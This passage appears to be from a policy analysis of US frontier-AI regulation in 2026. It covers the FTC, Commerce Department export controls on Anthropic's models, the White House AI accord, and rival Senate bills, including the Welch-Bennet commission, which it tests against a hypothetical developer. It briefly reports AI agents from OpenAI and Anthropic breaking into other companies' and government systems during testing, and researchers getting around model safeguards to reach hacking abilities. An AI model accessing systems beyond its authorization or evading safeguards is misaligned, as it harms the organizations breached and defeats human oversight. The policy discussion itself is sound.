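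The Senate would still have to confirm the new commission's members, and the commission would still have to take public comment, publish its reasons and defend its rules in court. The same requirements apply to the FTC, so after *Slaughter* the argument for a new commission has to rest on its expertise and powers. Gibson Dunn expects agency policy to change more from one administration to the next. FTC chairman Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which suggests how close the agency and the White House already are.

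Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote separately that the decision leaves agencies' vast powers intact and moves them to the president. He urged courts to limit those powers through other doctrines, including the rule that Congress must speak clearly when it lets agencies decide major questions. His argument, like *Loper Bright*, gives the sponsors of any new commission a reason to spell out its powers in detail.

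### Frontier models in 2026

While the FTC pursued false advertising, the Commerce Department became the main agency for frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests these models before release under voluntary agreements, but has no power to stop a release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal (2026).

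On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model." Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," and it provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short.

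Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use its new Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

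The department had often sent chip exporters private letters of this kind, but usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful, because the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over such use. One of Anthropic's customers sued. At a House hearing in July, the official in charge of export controls said that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

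On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the episode lasted 18 days. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, among other things.

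OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch in July. In early August it finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but it refused to publish the text (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, *Fortune*, 2026). In September, a coalition asked Trump to release it in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

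The White House changed its approach again that month, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing, which Trump called "morally binding." The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

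The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

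### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and right have called the administration's approach a licensing system in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The free-market James Madison Institute feared that officials who control a company's launch could extract concessions from it, first about safety and later about speech.

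"De facto pre-clearance" would be more accurate, because developers did not need a license to stay in business, but officials did decide when the public could use particular models. The label fits June and July much better than the September accord, which requires nobody's approval. Outsiders cannot read the framework that determines whether the June practice has become a lasting system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that even the list of covered models was unclear.

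The complaint about secrecy is the strongest of these, because companies cannot prepare for unpublished standards and the public cannot tell whether a delay reflects a real danger or a political grudge. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, which made the suspicion of a grudge hard to dismiss. Yet the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to pass a law letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

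### The case for existing agencies

The expertise of existing agencies is a better argument for relying on them than the events of June 2026. The Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and its reviewers understand how a missed tumor harms a patient, just as bank examiners understand lending and highway regulators understand braking distances. A central AI agency would have to hire its own experts or borrow them from other agencies. IBM made a version of this argument in 2023, and a commission convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommended that policymakers start by examining how existing laws apply.

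Free-market writers add that a new agency brings delay and bureaucracy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued that the federal government already has hundreds of agencies and that many of them can act on AI. The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of Bennet's precedents, supports the point about delay. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

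In 2023, Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued that existing agencies needed two new powers: to demand data and documents about important algorithms, and to write rules for those algorithms within the fields they already regulate. A labor regulator could then set standards for hiring software without waiting for a general AI law.

This works well for software with a definite use, but much less well for a frontier model, which may both write cover letters and find flaws in a bank's network. Each sector agency sees the customers in its own field, and none is responsible for the developer, so the senators' warning about gaps is persuasive here. Speed is also a weaker advantage than it sounds. The Commerce Department acted within days in June because it skipped public comment and outside review, while the FTC, which has to follow such procedures, can take years.

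In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a framework that would add to the FTC's duties, avoiding the delay of founding a new agency. But Congress would have to separately grant the FTC the power to penalize first violations, a faster rulemaking process and more engineers. The president could also still dismiss the commissioners.

### The test case under existing law

In this example, the hypothetical developer is again ready to release its model. The FTC could order the company to answer questions about its testing. It could also ask a court to block the launch, but it would have to show that the company was about to violate Section 5. Releasing a powerful model without a safety test does not in itself violate Section 5, so the request would probably fail unless the FTC had evidence of likely injury or of a false claim in the launch advertising.

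If the company advertised that outside experts had found the model safe, and no such experts existed, the FTC could bring a deception case after the release. It would probably win an order, with no civil penalty. If the company repeated the claim after that order, it could owe more than $50,000 for each violation. A court that counted 10,000 misled customers as separate violations could impose more than $500 million in penalties.

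The Commerce Department could test the model before release if the developer agreed. Under the June order, the developer could also offer up to 30 days of early access, or lawfully refuse. Because the order defines covered models by their hacking abilities, it might not cover a model whose only unusual skill was designing biological viruses.

The department could also send the developer a letter like Anthropic's, before or after the release. The developer would then have to identify every foreign person among its users and employees, or shut the model off for everyone. It would have trouble fighting the letter in court because the 2018 export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual statute on court review. A judge could still consider whether the department had exceeded its authority. If all of the developer's sales depended on the model, an 18-day shutdown would cost it almost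 $1 billion of its $20 billion in annual revenue, without any finding that it had broken a law.

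## The 2026 Welch-Bennet proposal and its rivals in the Senate

Welch and Bennet released a new version of their plan on September 23, 2026. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman had agreed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached US and Australian government websites. Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" and promised not to hinder the industry.

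### What the senators released

The proposal would create a Federal Digital Commission to "Prevent Catastrophic AI Risk" and "Regulate Big Tech," according to the headline of Bennet's announcement, which Targeted News Service distributed. The commission would carry out a pre-clearance review of frontier models. It could pause the release of a model that lacked necessary safeguards and fine a company up to 15 percent of its global revenue in the previous year.

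News coverage differed on the plan's name and status. Keith (2026), in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'*, called it reintroduced legislation for a "Federal Digital Platform Commission," the name in the 2023 bill. The sponsors' announcement is the better authority on both points. It uses the shorter name and the verb "release," which can apply to a text that senators have not formally introduced. Keith's opening also describes an agency that writes rules for platforms to protect consumers and competition, which fits the old bill better than the new proposal.

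The review and the power to pause a release are the main changes from 2023. The penalty cap dates from 2022, although it is prominent in the announcement.

The sponsors' emphasis has changed too. In 2023 Welch wanted an agency for "comprehensive oversight of social media companies," as MeriTalk quoted him. By 2026 catastrophic AI risk came first in the headline, and the agency's name no longer included "Platform." A review of models would also avoid the old doubt about whether a chatbot counts as a platform.

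The proposal also comes much closer to what Welch told Altman in 2023, that nobody should build an AI system without an independently tested license. But a review before release would still happen after the system was built. The September break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, so a review at release would have come too late to prevent them. To prevent such accidents, the commission would need authority over how developers train and test models internally.

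### How a review could work

The announcement's summary of the commission's powers does not define a frontier model, set a deadline for the review or specify which safeguards are necessary. These details would determine the commission's actual power, and existing law offers two quite different patterns.

A manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until it convinces the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, and a standard review takes about ten months. By contrast, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information. If officials want to stop the deal, they have to persuade a judge.

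"Pre-clearance" suggests the drug pattern, while a power to "pause" a release could fit either pattern. Ten months would be a very long wait for an AI developer. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, by late September, less than three months after the broad launch of GPT-5.6, though it decided not to release the new model because of safety concerns. But a 30-day limit would help only if the commission had enough skilled testers to find a serious problem in that time.

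Frontier models are also hard to define, since tests based on computing power or hacking ability each leave gaps. A commission has an advantage here over the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill if Congress lets it revise the definition through rulemaking.

The standard for a pause may be even harder to define, because there is no agreed measure of safety. Neel Guha and co-authors raised this objection to licensing, and it applies equally to pre-clearance. The commission could start with narrower questions, such as whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon or whether outsiders can steal its weights. A statute that listed such questions would also survive a court challenge more easily than one that only required "necessary safeguards."

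A company could probably challenge a pause in court. Unless Congress provides otherwise, federal law lets companies challenge an agency's final decisions and ask a judge to order action that the agency has unreasonably delayed. The government might argue that a temporary pause is not a final decision, so the sponsors should include a deadline and a fast appeal.

Developers might also argue that the review violates the First Amendment, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export rules requiring a license to post encryption source code online were unconstitutional for this reason, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The argument is weaker for model weights, which people run but do not read. It would still be a serious risk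 for a law that held back open models without a deadline.

These protections matter more after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president could replace commissioners for refusing to pause a rival's model or trying to pause a friend's. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June shows why a developer would worry about that.

### The rival plans

While Welch and Bennet wanted a new agency, Senate Commerce Committee negotiators were considering more power for the Commerce Department. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Under the negotiators' draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic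 Risks* (2026). The draft called this a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

The draft has a practical advantage because the department already tests frontier models through CAISI. But it would give firmer legal powers to the same office that cut off Anthropic's models in June without outside review. A commission at least has to decide by a vote of several members, even if the president can dismiss them.

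Other senators tried to pass AI safety bills quickly by requesting unanimous consent, which any senator can do and a single objection defeats. On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. According to Lau and colleagues, Republican senators stopped two such attempts that month. An objection avoids a recorded vote, so it gives little idea of how many senators would have supported either bill.

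Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would require much less of developers. They would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered frontier model at least 21 days before release. Early access, which developers can refuse under the June executive order, would become a legal duty. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the government would not have to approve the release and could not compel the developer to fix anything. Officials who found something alarming would have to rely on persuasion or another law.

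Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes its six principles, which are meant to guide Congress and the executive branch in addressing catastrophic risks and other harms. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) singled out the framework's role for federal testing. Like the 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley plan, the framework still lacks legislative text.

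Vermont's other senator, the independent Bernie Sanders, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the most drastic plan on the same day that Welch and Bennet released theirs. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department would have Cabinet rank (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), so a secretary chosen by the president would run it.

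Sanders asked whether people really want a system that could act independently of human control once it became smarter than they are. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Because the bill covers development, it addresses accidents during testing, which a review at release would miss. Its weak point is the definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" as well as any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first part is so broad that a prosecutor and a developer could disagree about whether it covers models already on sale, and the answer would determine whether people face prison.

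### Industry, free-market critics and state law

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require model evaluators to be licensed. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reported that the draft counted an event as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage.

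Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since the government had shut off its models without a hearing. But the word "imminent" in its draft sets a standard that is hard to meet before a release, when nobody has misused the model. Officials would have to prove an approaching disaster from test results alone, about a product the developer understands far better than they do. The Welch-Bennet proposal would let the commission act while the evidence was still incomplete. Safety advocates had good grounds for calling Anthropic's draft weak, particularly since the company had earlier asked for government authority to block dangerous models.

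The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, preferred to leave most of the work to the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the companies' voluntary commitments with the White House "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained unanswered. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state rules. Londono considered a patchwork of state laws costly, confusing and self-defeating.

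More than a dozen advocacy groups had taken the opposite position on September 16. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter came a week before the Welch-Bennet proposal was released, so it is not an endorsement, but a commission with power over model releases would meet much of the demand for binding standards. The groups also wanted outside examination of models before companies used them internally, which a release review would not provide.

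Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would immediately affect state efforts to oversee AI. California had just created a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and Florida was trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Londono's argument is strongest for release decisions, because a developer can hardly launch a model in 49 states while the fiftieth reviews it. It is much weaker for rules on children's chatbots or workplace software, where companies already adapt their products to local law. If Congress overrode the states before a federal reviewer was ready, nobody would be checking AI systems in the meantime.

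Welch has sided with the states. In January he joined Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and others on a bill to stop the administration from carrying out an executive order against state AI laws, according to Welch's *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump’s Illegal Executive Order* (2026). A broad override of state laws in the commission plan would therefore be surprising, though Republicans might demand one in exchange for their votes.

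### The test case under the 2026 plans

The imaginary developer now has to submit its most capable model to the Federal Digital Commission. The release goes ahead if the reviewers are satisfied, but they can pause it until the company fixes the problem if they find that the model helps users design viruses and that its safeguards are easy to get around.

Suppose the new model would add $4 billion a year in sales. A 30-day review would delay about $330 million of that, and the company would keep selling its older models in the meantime. A ten-month review would delay about $3.3 billion. The maximum penalty for releasing the model before the review ended would be $3 billion, as under the 2023 bill. With a ten-month review, a reckless developer might earn more by breaking the law than by waiting, unless the commission could get a court order to take the model down. With a 30-day review, the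 same penalty would be about nine times the delayed sales.

Under the Commerce Committee draft, the developer could launch unless the commerce secretary doubted its precautions and blocked the model. Warner's bill would give the National Security Agency 21 days with the model. The company could then release it regardless of the agency's findings. Under the Sanders bill, the company might have had to stop work on the model long before launch. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need to convince a judge that the virus problem could soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It might succeed if testers had produced a working design, but probably not if they had only shown that the safeguards were poor.

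### The next Congress

Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, so Welch and Bennet would have to introduce their plan in the new Congress whether they had formally introduced it in this one or only released it. Both will still be in the Senate, since their terms last until January 2029. Bennet ran for governor of Colorado but lost the Democratic primary on June 30, as Paul (2026) reported in *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*.

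Democrats will control the new Congress after midterm elections that many called a "blue tidal wave," according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, which puts her testing framework in a better position than the Welch-Bennet plan, whose sponsors are outside the committee's leadership. But Democrats have not agreed on how to regulate AI. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who favored compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping regulation.

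By November, senators were also divided over procedure. One senator proposed a select committee on AI, and Senate Democrats were debating whether this was the best way to move quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A select committee could study the whole subject, which is now divided among several committees. However, select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees might then have to consider its proposals themselves.

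Investigations are likely to come sooner than a new law, because Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects inquiries to begin early in 2027 and advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Passing a law would be much harder, because a Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump could veto it.

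Democrats who support the Welch-Bennet plan would also have to consider who would run the commission. If the plan became law before January 2029, Trump would nominate the first members. The Senate could reject his nominees, but the commission could not review any models until it had members.
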